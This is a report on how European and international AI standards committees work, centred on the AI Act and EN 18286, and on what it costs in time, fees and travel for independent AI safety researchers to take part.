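# Independent AI Safety Researchers in Standards Committees: Costs, Incentives and the Case for Funding Them

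## How standards committees work and who may join them

Committees of experts write technical standards for artificial intelligence, which describe how organisations should build, test, document and manage AI systems. The international committee on AI standards first met in 2018, and a European one followed in 2021. Both are part of a much older system that produces standards for plugs, lifts and medical devices, and both follow its rules.

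People who work on AI safety are interested in these committees mainly because of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements in general terms. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Legislators largely left it to standards committees to decide what level is appropriate and how to test for it. Companies that sell AI systems have an obvious reason to send staff, but academics and nonprofit researchers may also join. An *independent expert* is a participant who receives no money from affected firms for their salary or seat. A *dedicated participant* is an independent expert employed or funded mainly to do standards work.

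### Standards, laws, guidelines and company policies

A standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after a committee reached consensus on it. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity. The recognised bodies at world level are ISO and IEC (for electrical technology). In Europe they are CEN, CENELEC (also for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are *national bodies*, one organisation or committee per country, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in the United Kingdom.

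A standard is a voluntary document published by a private organisation, and no single author controls its text. Competing firms, foreign delegations and consumer groups can all object to a draft before publication. A law, by contrast, is binding because a legislature adopted it. A government guideline is voluntary, like a standard, but the agency that wrote it can revise it on its own authority. A company's own policy, such as an AI developer's published safety framework, commits only that company, which can amend it at any time.

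### From request to citation: the case of EN 18286

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only European AI standard that has so far gone from a political request to legal effect. Quality management means the procedures a company uses to make sure that what it builds keeps meeting the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector.

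In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for these standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking a system against the rules). CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the August 2025 deadline in the Commission's revised request, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

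The work fell to CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21. The Danish national body runs the committee's secretariat. The European Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that came out the same year as the request, though this would have been easier. It explained why in February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the AI Act in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the ISO kind of risk very well and still hurt people. The committee therefore had to write a new text, and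 its members spend much of their time on definitions like that of risk.

A *working group* of individual experts drafts each standard, and the committee above it is made up of national delegations. EN 18286 belonged to JTC 21's Working Group 2, "Operational aspects". An *editor*, or project leader, keeps the draft and proposes how to resolve each comment on it. Good editors seem to be scarce. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* includes "People who can write (!)" in a list of the talents the committee needs.

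European Commission officials attend these meetings as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and, according to the Commission, found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

When a working group finishes a draft, the draft goes to *public enquiry*, the period in which anyone may comment through a national body. Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, gives the dates of the enquiry on EN 18286 as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Each country has a *mirror committee* that follows the European one and decides the national position. For EN 18286, DIN (2026) names a German committee on "Foundational standards and conformity".

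The national bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote. In October 2025 the two organisations decided that JTC 21 could temporarily skip this vote after a positive enquiry. Lumenova AI reports that the revised text of EN 18286 still went through formal approval after the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and published it that month.

After publication, the Commission still had to assess the standard and cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, before it had any special legal standing. The assessors use a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed on. They ask, among other things, whether the requirements fit the legislation, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory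 purposes* reports that the citation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The process had taken three years and five months from first request to citation.

### Why a voluntary text carries legal weight

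A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal. The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), part of the AI Act, gives anyone who follows such a standard a *presumption of conformity*, which means they are presumed to have met the legal requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

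A firm that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, must run a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act. The firm may design its own, but if an authority asks questions, the firm has to show that its system satisfies the Article. If it follows EN 18286 instead, the authority must presume that the firm complies unless the authority can prove otherwise. The Commission's FAQ describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

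A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Every harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law. According to Lumenova AI, EN 18286 covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which concerns technical documentation, so a firm that followed it would not be presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight or robustness.

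Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most firms will probably use one where it exists, because without it they would have a weaker position in any argument with a regulator. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials. The Commission accepts this once a standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, but says that drafts have no such status.

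The Commission has several checks on the committee's decisions. It can refuse to cite a standard, and can cite one only after a positive assessment. National governments and the European Parliament can object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if standards fail, though in February 2026 it had no plans to. In a November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman judged the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful and substantive and found no maladministration, but urged more openness.

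All of these checks apply to a text that someone else has written. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows procedure and matches the law's essential requirements. If two test methods would both satisfy the Act but one is much more demanding, the experts in the working group and the national bodies that vote choose between them. This is the main reason to think a seat in the working group could be worth having.

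### How the international, European and American committees fit together

National bodies are the voting members of the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its working groups cover subjects such as data, trustworthiness and use cases, and it shares joint groups with other committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its chair and committee manager both came from the United States, and its working group convenors came from countries including Canada, Ireland, Japan and China. Its standards have no automatic legal force, but governments and customers can require them.

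JTC 21 is separate from SC 42 but closely tied to it. CEN-CENELEC tasks JTC 21 with adopting international standards, particularly SC 42's, where they suit Europe, and with writing its own where European law or values call for something different. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets them develop texts jointly, but in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

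The committees have worked together more closely on logging. Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in spring 2026, just as JTC 21's counterpart went to enquiry. Smith, who has edited several SC 42 documents, presents the two as a division of labour. Some of what ends up in European practice therefore starts in SC 42, and an independent expert who follows only one committee can miss much of the debate.

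In the United States the national body is ANSI, a private organisation. The committee that works out the American position on SC 42's texts is INCITS/AI, so it is the American mirror committee. Organisations join it, review SC 42 drafts, write comments and vote on what the United States should say; the country then has a single vote in SC 42. INCITS/AI has no corresponding place in JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC have only European members. (Britain's BSI has remained one since the country left the EU, so British researchers can still enter through it.)

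The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that does measurement work, sends staff to standards committees, and publishes voluntary guidance. Its name causes some confusion, but it neither casts the American vote in SC 42 nor regulates AI developers. Its best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is a government guideline in the terms above. In 2025 NIST also began a pilot in which it prepares preliminary texts, or "zero drafts", takes public comments on them, and then offers them to standards bodies as a starting point. A researcher can comment on these drafts without joining any committee.

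### The ways in

Most researchers join through their national standards body. It admits people to its mirror committee, where they can read drafts and debate the country's comments and its vote. It can also nominate them as experts to a working group in SC 42 or JTC 21. Those experts write the text but have no formal vote in the working group, which decides by consensus. A researcher who wants both to write clauses and to influence a national vote therefore has to join both the mirror committee and the working group.

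A second way to join is through a *liaison organisation*, which has a formal link to a committee but is not a national member. SC 42 had more than 80 liaisons in November 2024, though many were with other ISO and IEC committees. Nineteen were in Category A, for outside organisations that contribute across a committee's work, and two were in Category C, for those that contribute to a working group. Liaison organisations can send experts and submit comments. ISO expects them to be associations with an international or at least broadly regional membership, so a single university laboratory would struggle to qualify, but an association of AI safety institutes might be eligible.

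European law gives a special position to four associations, the *Annex III organisations*, which take the name from an annex to the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. They receive EU funding and have a right to take part, but no vote. All four follow JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards, for small firms, which provides the convenor of Working Group 2, where experts wrote EN 18286.
- ANEC, for consumers, which has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.
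- ETUC, for workers, which leads a task group on widening participation.
- ECOS, for the environment, which the Commission describes as less active on AI.

A researcher cannot simply sign up as an Annex III organisation, but can work as an expert for one.

Finally, anyone can comment on a draft during public enquiry, when the national body posts it and collects responses. The Cypriot body CYS, for instance, listed a JTC 21 draft on computer vision tasks among its enquiries in July 2026. Some bodies take comments earlier. BSI's page *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* let the British public comment on a proposed document before JTC 21 had drafted it.

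| Way in | See drafts? | Write text? | Vote? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National body, as mirror committee member | Yes | Only through national comments | Has a say in the country's vote |
| National body, as working group expert | Yes, the group's own | Yes | No |
| Liaison organisation | Yes, within the scope of the liaison | Yes, through its experts | No |
| Annex III organisation (Europe only) | Yes | Yes, through its experts | No |
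| Comment at public enquiry | Only the enquiry draft | Can propose changes | No |

The last row differs from the others more than the table shows, because by the time of the enquiry the experts have settled the structure and most of the definitions, often over several years. An outsider sees the result but not the discussion behind it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers who want details to their national body.

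### What exists now, and when the law applies

As of late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI standard cited under the AI Act. JTC 21 has finished other documents that do not carry the presumption of conformity, including EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. SC 42 has published considerably more, including ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management.

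Most of the standards the Commission requested are still pending. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists drafts (marked by the prefix "pr") on risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (the three parts of prEN 18229), the accuracy of computer vision systems (prEN 18281) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). These drafts cover much of the Act's technical core, and an expert who joined in late 2026 could still affect some of them.

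The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models. Article 40 would let harmonised standards cover these models, but the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. It relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. JTC 21's requested standards concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so a researcher worried mainly about the most capable models would currently find little in them that directly addresses that concern.

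The delay in the standards has already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and its recitals name the late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected. The main dates are now these:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans on certain AI practices began to apply.
- 2 August 2025: the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply.
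- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules began to apply, and enforcement started.
- 2 December 2026: further bans took effect, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's own Annex III, such as hiring (this annex has nothing to do with the Annex III organisations).
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

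The amending regulation also calls on the Commission to request further standards for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. These requests would probably create more work for the committees.

A qualified researcher in most European countries or the United States can legitimately join at least one of the committees, and much of the standards text is still unwritten. Five obstacles still keep people away: the time the work takes, the cost of fees, travel and salaries, closed documents that outsiders must often pay to read, confidentiality rules that limit what participants may share, and the lack of academic credit for the work.

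## How much time committee work takes

Lack of time keeps many organisations out of standards committees. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, included a small survey of civil society groups that had relevant expertise but took no part in JTC 21. Most were certain they did not have the time, one was unsure, and lack of time was the barrier they named most often.

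"Time commitment" can mean how many years a project lasts, how many hours a week it takes, or how long a newcomer needs to become useful. Each is a problem for different people. A doctoral student may have enough time each week but graduate before the project ends, while a professor may be in the job for another twenty years but too busy to take part.

### How many years a project lasts

Two of the institute's interviewees, David Filip of ISO and Philippe Saint-Aubin of the trade union confederation ETUC, said that a European or international standard generally takes two to five years, and closer to five in new areas such as AI. Their estimate has proved accurate, although the institute interviewed few people and did so before any standard for the AI Act was finished. EN 18286 took three years and two months from the Commission's request to publication. That includes a late start, which Corporate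 Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, blames on a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 in its report *Bias baked in*. The standards still pending from the same request have already taken longer.

Procedure fixes part of this time, and experts cannot shorten it by working harder. ISO registered the draft of its logging standard on 17 September 2025, allowed time for translation, opened a three-month ballot on 18 November and closed it on 10 February 2026. Those steps took nearly five months. The European enquiry on EN 18286 lasted twelve weeks, and the working group could not deal with the full set of comments until the enquiry closed.

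### How many hours it takes

Saint-Aubin estimated that work on one standard takes two to ten hours a month, including meetings, reading and written comments. Early drafting takes the least time. The load approaches ten hours during *comment resolution*, when the working group decides what to do with each proposed change to a draft.

Most academics could probably find ten hours a month, but Saint-Aubin gave these figures before JTC 21 reached its busiest stage, and they look low for its most contested drafts. In 2025 a draft on risk management received more than 1,300 internal comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The quality management draft received more than 1,100. At three minutes per comment, the risk management comments would take 65 hours of meetings, though this is only a rough guide because groups can deal with trivial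 comments in batches. The group started in September, and in December it was still finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests". An expert with ten hours a month would have had about 40 hours in that period for meetings and reading combined.

The hours also add up because a committee works on many drafts at once. Six drafts in comment resolution would take 60 hours a month at Saint-Aubin's rate, more than a third of a full-time job. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part actively in meetings while consolidating everyone's feedback was "a full-time job". Her figure is much higher than her colleague's partly because ETUC has to collect the views of national unions and turn them into one position, which an academic who speaks only as an expert doesn't have to do.

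The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, surveyed its community about working time in 2024, and the results fall between these two accounts. Regular participants reported a median of nine hours a week, compared with two for a less active group. The IETF has different rules and no AI Act deadline, so the comparison is loose, but nine hours a week seems plausible for someone who follows several drafts seriously.

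JTC 21 has better data. In 2025 it surveyed its members on topics including how much time they spent on committee work, and it published the results internally that August. According to ETUC, it had already issued a health and safety paper in March 2025 with advice on managing the stress that heavy workloads cause experts.

### How long a newcomer needs

Nobody seems to have properly measured how long newcomers take to learn committee work, but they should probably expect to spend most of a year before contributing much. An expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents, though this is one person's experience and a well-organised national body may be much faster. The consumer association ANEC set up a task force in February 2025 to train nine consumer professionals for work in their national mirror committees, and planned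 to run it until the end of the year.

New members have to learn the drafting rules, the vocabulary, the state of a dozen related documents, and who usually objects to what. Some of the other members have done this work for twenty years. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress, whom the Ada Lovelace Institute also interviewed, called the jargon "a real barrier".

The committees know that newcomers need time to learn the work. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat, lists the large number of experts new to standards drafting among the "issues to navigate" and includes a request that national bodies support them. Lauriane Aufrant, an expert whose work the StandICT funding programme describes, judged the pool of experts too small for what the Commission had requested and began running onboarding sessions. AFNOR has been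 preparing training materials with EU money, and in 2025 SC 42 surveyed its national members on how they bring in and keep new people. A good course could shorten the technical part of the learning period, but it would do less for the part that depends on other experts getting to know the newcomer.

### What commenters, working group experts and editors do

A *commenter* reads a draft and proposes changes, either during public enquiry or through a mirror committee. Commenting on a single enquiry probably takes a few days within a twelve-week period, with no travel. The period can be shorter because some countries close their national consultation before the European deadline. Many mirror committee members do less. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write standards.

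A *working group expert* also drafts clauses and argues for them in meetings, most of which take place online. The main trips are to plenaries, where national delegations decide on the committee's programme. In 2025 JTC 21 met for four days in Stavanger and four in Copenhagen, while SC 42 met for five days in New Delhi and five in Sydney. Someone who attended all four in person would have spent 18 days in meetings, not counting travel. Experts can skip some of these trips, since the Stavanger meeting allowed people to attend online.

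An editor has the most work, because they have to propose an answer to every comment before the group can discuss it. At ten minutes each, 1,300 comments would take about 217 hours, or more than five working weeks. The editor then has to attend the meetings, write up the results and keep the text consistent with the other standards.

In 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, advertised for a full-time researcher to write and revise standards and sit on committees. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Standards Researcher* lists two to six trips a year for the job. SaferAI's standardisation lead, James Gealy, co-leads the project for JTC 21's risk management standard and also edits an SC 42 document on testing large language models, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. It seems unlikely that anyone could do both in their spare time.

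The table gives rough figures for each role. The hours for a single enquiry and for editors are estimates.

| Role | Hours | Trips a year | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commenter | A few days for one enquiry, or 2 to 10 hours a month for each draft | None | 12 weeks, or longer in a mirror committee |
| Working group expert | About 10 hours a month for one draft in comment resolution, about 9 hours a week for several | 0 to 4 | 2 to 5 years per standard |
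| Editor or project leader | Half-time to full-time in busy periods | 2 to 6 | The whole project |

### Why missing meetings is costly

Committee work is harder to fit in because experts can't choose when to do all of it. They can read drafts and write comments in their free time, but the group resolves those comments in meetings. If an independent expert misses the meeting, there is usually nobody else to explain their comments, answer objections or accept compromise wording. A company with several people on the committee can send someone else.

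Experts can try to reopen a settled point, as they did with the 400 reconsideration requests on risk management, but someone has to make the request and be present when the group discusses it. Since November 2025, JTC 21 has also planned its work around strict time limits for resolving comments, so each reopened point takes time the group needs for other work.

Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some national consumer organisations had lost their good standing under the rules of their national bodies after missing meetings, and that those bodies then disregarded their contributions.

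The civil society representatives the institute interviewed thought they had to attend all or nearly all of a working group's meetings to be credible. Saint-Aubin advised joining early, when less is at stake, because the group will disregard the views of someone who first joins at the later, more important stages. Towers added that an inexperienced person who misses one meeting may no longer understand the proposal under discussion. Two free hours every week are therefore more useful than a free fortnight in August, even though the fortnight contains nearly as many working hours as nine months of two-hour weeks.

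In slides from a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event for committee officers, ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. This seems about right for editors and for organisations that follow the whole programme, but it is too strong for an individual who follows one draft.

### The October 2025 measures to speed up the work

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. On 30 September their Technical Board, which oversees all their standards work, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had gone through enquiry. Between 14 and 16 October the Board took further measures to try to make the key standards available by the end of 2026.

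CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that if JTC 21 used its new permission to skip the formal vote, it would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The board also asked for a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

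People leading work on several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal consensus process, objecting in particular to giving the drafts to hand-picked experts, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports that committee members feared serious unintended consequences and thought that involving fewer people and cutting steps would weaken consensus. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where people disagree about values as well as engineering. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

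JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, then worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that, ETUC reported, took the concerns into account. His slides, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025), had set out the dilemma a month before the decisions. He described the consensus of all relevant stakeholders as the "invisible" product of standardisation and the source of its legitimacy, but complained that some stakeholders put their own interests above the need for a timely compromise. He listed procedural exceptions as one remedy.

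People disagreed about what caused the delay as well as how to fix it. ETUC reported that Commission officials at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 attributed it largely to a shortage of technical expertise and supported the board's decisions. If they were right, more skilled independent experts would speed up the work. Hallensleben's account is closer to a different explanation, that the main cause was disagreement among some 200 people with very different interests. In that case, new members might slow the work down, at least while they were learning. Both causes probably played a part, and a new member who can write clear requirements is more useful than one who only sends comments.

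The effects in 2026 were mixed. JTC 21 did not use the shortcut for EN 18286. The committee had expected a working draft on bias in December 2025 but circulated it in March 2026. It then held a five-week consultation, and ETUC sent in proposals, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. So people outside the small drafting group could still comment on at least one of the disputed subjects. In late October 2026, about two months before the target date, CEN and CENELEC said the AI Act standards were in the "final stretch" before publication.

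The October measures sped up the process mainly by fitting the same work into fewer weeks. A group that must resolve 1,000 comments in two months will meet more often than one that has six months, and an expert with one free day a week will miss more of the meetings. A faster process could still help people with little time, because a two-year project is easier to finish than a five-year one, especially for someone on a temporary contract. The freeze on new projects also left fewer documents to follow.

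Newcomers were at a further disadvantage because only people who were already active could join the drafting group. Even a good comment might also have to wait for the next edition. On balance, such a fast process favours people who do standards work full-time. The problem will probably outlast the 2025 measures, since the Commission proposed in October 2026 to shorten standard-setting more generally.

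### Three people with limited time

A doctoral student with three years left who joined on the day of the Commission's request in May 2023 would have run out of time two months before EN 18286 was published. A slow start could use up another nine months. The hours are less of a problem, since working on one draft for ten hours a month takes about six per cent of a full-time schedule. Doctoral researchers do take part, and ETUC's newsletter mentions one at Aalto University who is also a member of the Finnish standards association.

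Such a student would do best to follow one draft without becoming its editor. Picking a project whose next stage falls within the three years would also help. JTC 21 plans to start on new versions of its standards immediately after publishing the first ones, and its Working Group 2 planned to begin a catalogue of AI risks in 2026. A newcomer could join either project near the beginning.

A professor with one day a week has about as much time as the median regular participant in the IETF, and can stay for the five years that a difficult standard may need. That is enough time to work on one or two drafts in one committee. Following both JTC 21 and SC 42 would be hard, because attending all four plenaries in 2025 would have used 18 of roughly 45 available days. Editing a draft like the one on risk management would be harder still, because preparing answers to its comments would take about 27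 eight-hour days. The main difficulty is that meetings do not all fall on the professor's free day, so a department that lets the professor reschedule teaching may help more than one that offers a few extra hours.

A nonprofit with a one-year grant can pay for plenty of hours of committee work, but the standards project will almost certainly outlast the grant. AI Standards Lab, which writes contributions on AI risk management, advertised for two or three full-time analysts to write text for JTC 21 on contracts of eight to twelve months, starting in February or March 2024. Even the longest of those contracts would have ended around March 2025, before the committee circulated its risk management draft and received the 1,300 comments. Unless the Lab found more money, the analysts would have left before others proposed changes to their text.

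A one-year grant makes more sense for a nonprofit that already has a trusted member in the working group. New staff can write proposals from their first month, and the established member can defend those proposals in meetings after the staff's contracts end. If the nonprofit has no such member, most of the grant may be spent while new staff are still learning. The funder should then either plan for a second and third year or pay for something smaller, such as detailed comments on a draft that is about to enter enquiry.

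## Membership fees, travel and salaries

Committees do not pay the experts who write their standards. BSI's *Standards-Makers Policy* (2023) describes the work as voluntary and "self-funded", so the expert or an employer has to cover the costs. These are a membership fee, travel to meetings, and the expert's salary for the time spent on the work. *Money makes the world go round*, published by the German occupational safety commission KAN, divides the costs similarly, counting DIN's fee as a direct cost and travel and working time as indirect ones.

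For anyone who does much committee work, the membership fee is a smaller cost than travel or salary, often by a wide margin. It gets attention because it arrives as an invoice. It matters mainly to people whose employers will give them time for the work but not money.

### What countries pay and what participants pay

Researchers don't pay dues to ISO or IEC, which collect them from national bodies. But a national body may charge its own committee members a fee, which a researcher has to budget for.

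ANSI passes on a little of the international cost to the organisations that run American mirror groups. According to its *Additional assessment fees*, such an organisation owes $575 for each ISO committee in which its group gives the country full participating membership. INCITS runs the group for SC 42. If twenty organisations shared that $575, each would pay less than $30, so the charge accounts for almost none of a fee of several thousand dollars.

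### What the national bodies charge

National standards bodies in several countries charge no fee for taking part. The Open Data Institute's *British Standards Institute (BSI)* states that BSI charges no fee to join a committee or comment on a draft. Its AI committee follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to BSI's *ART/1*, so one free membership covers the international and the European work. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), a survey of national bodies and the people who deal with them, lists Austria, Ireland and Cyprus as free for everyone. Luxembourg's national body, ILNAS, also let people take part for free in about 2016, when Hoerold presented its work to local businesses. However, ILNAS opens read-only accounts only after payment, according to its *Inscription aux comités techniques de normalisation*.

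DIN, Germany's national standards body, charges by the seat. A place for one expert in one or two of its internal committees costs €1,350, and the price rises in steps to €16,200 for fifteen seats or more. Experts from public research institutions pay nothing. DIN's list of exemptions does not include private nonprofits, but some of them might pay less by joining as associations. In 2024, membership cost €500 for an association with up to ten staff, and since 2025 DIN has waived the basic charge for two experts from each member association. An organisation that qualified would pay roughly €500 for two experts instead of €2,700, but a research institute might have trouble qualifying as an association.

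French standards committees may ask their members to share the cost of developing a standard under the *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation* (2009), published in the Journal officiel de la République française. As adopted, the decree exempts public teaching and research bodies, representative trade unions, nationally approved consumer and environmental associations, and most firms with fewer than 250 staff. AFNOR's *Comment participer ?*, a brochure from about 2018, mentions full exemptions for some organisations but gives no price for the rest. UNM, the French bureau for mechanical engineering standards, does publish prices. Its *Tarif commissions 2026* (2026) lists €1,275 for the committee on gas turbines and €2,875 for the one on geometrical specifications, which gives a rough idea of what a large firm might pay for a seat on an AI committee.

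Membership is cheaper in Belgium. NBN's *Join us!* lists a fee of €640 a year for the first committee and €530 for each additional one. Academics pay half, and groups that defend workers, consumers or the environment join for free.

The highest fees in this comparison are American. Membership of INCITS's committee on digital product passports costs $8,500 for a company with more than $10 million in revenue, $5,000 for a smaller company, and $2,500 for a university or nonprofit (*DPP Membership Fees*). Any organisation can apply in writing for a full or partial waiver. INCITS/AI may charge different fees.

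In *AI en standaarden*, the Dutch government adviser Willy Tadema (2024) told prospective members of NEN's AI committee in the Netherlands that members can work in both JTC 21 and SC 42. The slides do not include the price of membership.

| Country and body | Normal charge | Universities | Nonprofits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, DIN | €1,350 per expert for one or two seats | Free for public research institutions | No general exemption; member associations get a waiver for two experts |
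| France, AFNOR | No price in AFNOR's brochure; UNM asks €1,275 and €2,875 for two of its committees | Free if public | Free for unions and for approved consumer and environmental groups |
| United Kingdom, BSI | Free | Free | Free |
| Netherlands, NEN | No price in Tadema's slides | No figure | No figure |
| Luxembourg, ILNAS | Free in about 2016; a fee for read-only access | Free | Free |
| Belgium, NBN | €640 a year, then €530 per further committee | Half price | Free for groups defending workers, consumers or the environment |
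| United States, INCITS (product passports) | $5,000 or $8,500 per company | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Austria, Ireland and Cyprus | Free | Free | Free |

A professor at a public university therefore pays nothing in most of these European countries. A private institute that studies AI risk has more trouble qualifying for an exemption. DIN looks for public research bodies, which rules it out, and NBN looks for groups that defend workers, consumers or the environment, which it doesn't obviously do. In France it could try to qualify as a small enterprise. National bodies wrote their exemptions with older kinds of public-interest group in mind, so an AI safety nonprofit may have to argue its case in each country.

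### IEEE, ETSI and the ITU

Some standards bodies admit people or organisations directly, without a national body in between. One of these, the engineers' association IEEE, can be very cheap to take part in. Its *DASC Meeting Fees* sets the 2026 charge for the design automation committee at $40. Voting on IEEE standards requires a separate membership of the IEEE Standards Association.

ETSI, the European telecommunications body, depends heavily on dues from its member organisations because, as the European Commission notes, it gives its standards away for free.

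The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, would be the hardest of these bodies for an independent expert to afford. ITU's *Membership fees* lists annual dues of 31,800 Swiss francs for a full member of its standards arm and 10,600 for an associate, which can take part in one study group. Universities pay 3,975 francs, more than ten times what NBN charges an academic for a committee.

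### Why bodies charge at all

A committee costs money even when its experts work for free. Somebody has to employ the committee manager, run the document platform, organise the votes and pay the international dues. National bodies cover these costs mainly by selling standards, taking public money or charging participants.

DIN gets most of its income from selling standards, publications and services. Project money from industry, public funding and membership fees make up the rest. When DIN runs the secretariat of a European or international committee, it asks interested organisations to finance that work separately. According to DIN, they pay at least €3,000 per committee, usually under three-year contracts.

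Public money pays for some of the free places. Nearly half of the national bodies in the European Commission's survey are government agencies, which are common in small countries such as Cyprus and in central and eastern Europe. The survey also lists countries, including France and Ireland, where the government pays the national body to admit particular groups.

Standards bodies that charge nothing to sit on their committees often have to charge for the standards themselves, as BSI does. Unless governments made up the difference, abolishing committee fees everywhere might therefore raise the price of standards, which is a separate obstacle.

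National bodies and their observers also disagree about whether fees are good in principle. AFNOR presents its fee as the price of a service, since members get help planning their standards strategy. That help is useful to a company, but probably much less useful to a researcher who wants to fix one clause. The Open Data Institute sees BSI's free model as protection against undue influence by funders. This is a fair point about BSI's income, but the protection is limited because companies still pay the salaries of the people they send and can afford to send more of them.

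### A multinational and a nonprofit with one office

Fees are a much heavier burden for small organisations than for large ones, even where everyone pays the same. INCITS's top rate starts at $10 million in revenue, so a firm with $11 million pays as much as one of the largest companies in the world. DIN charges the same standard price for one expert whether the expert comes from a carmaker or from a private, five-person institute that is not a DIN member.

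The bigger difference arises because each country has its own mirror committee and vote. A company with subsidiaries in several countries can join several of these committees and argue for the same wording in each.

Suppose a firm places one expert in each of six countries. It would pay €1,350 in Germany, €640 in Belgium, perhaps €2,000 in France, going by UNM's prices, and nothing in Britain, Ireland or Austria. The firm would have a say in six national positions for about €4,000 a year. It would still have to persuade the other members of each committee, who may be its competitors, and it would need six people with time to spare. If each spent a day a month on the work, and a full-time post cost €100,000 a year, their time would cost €30,000 a year, more than seven times the fees.

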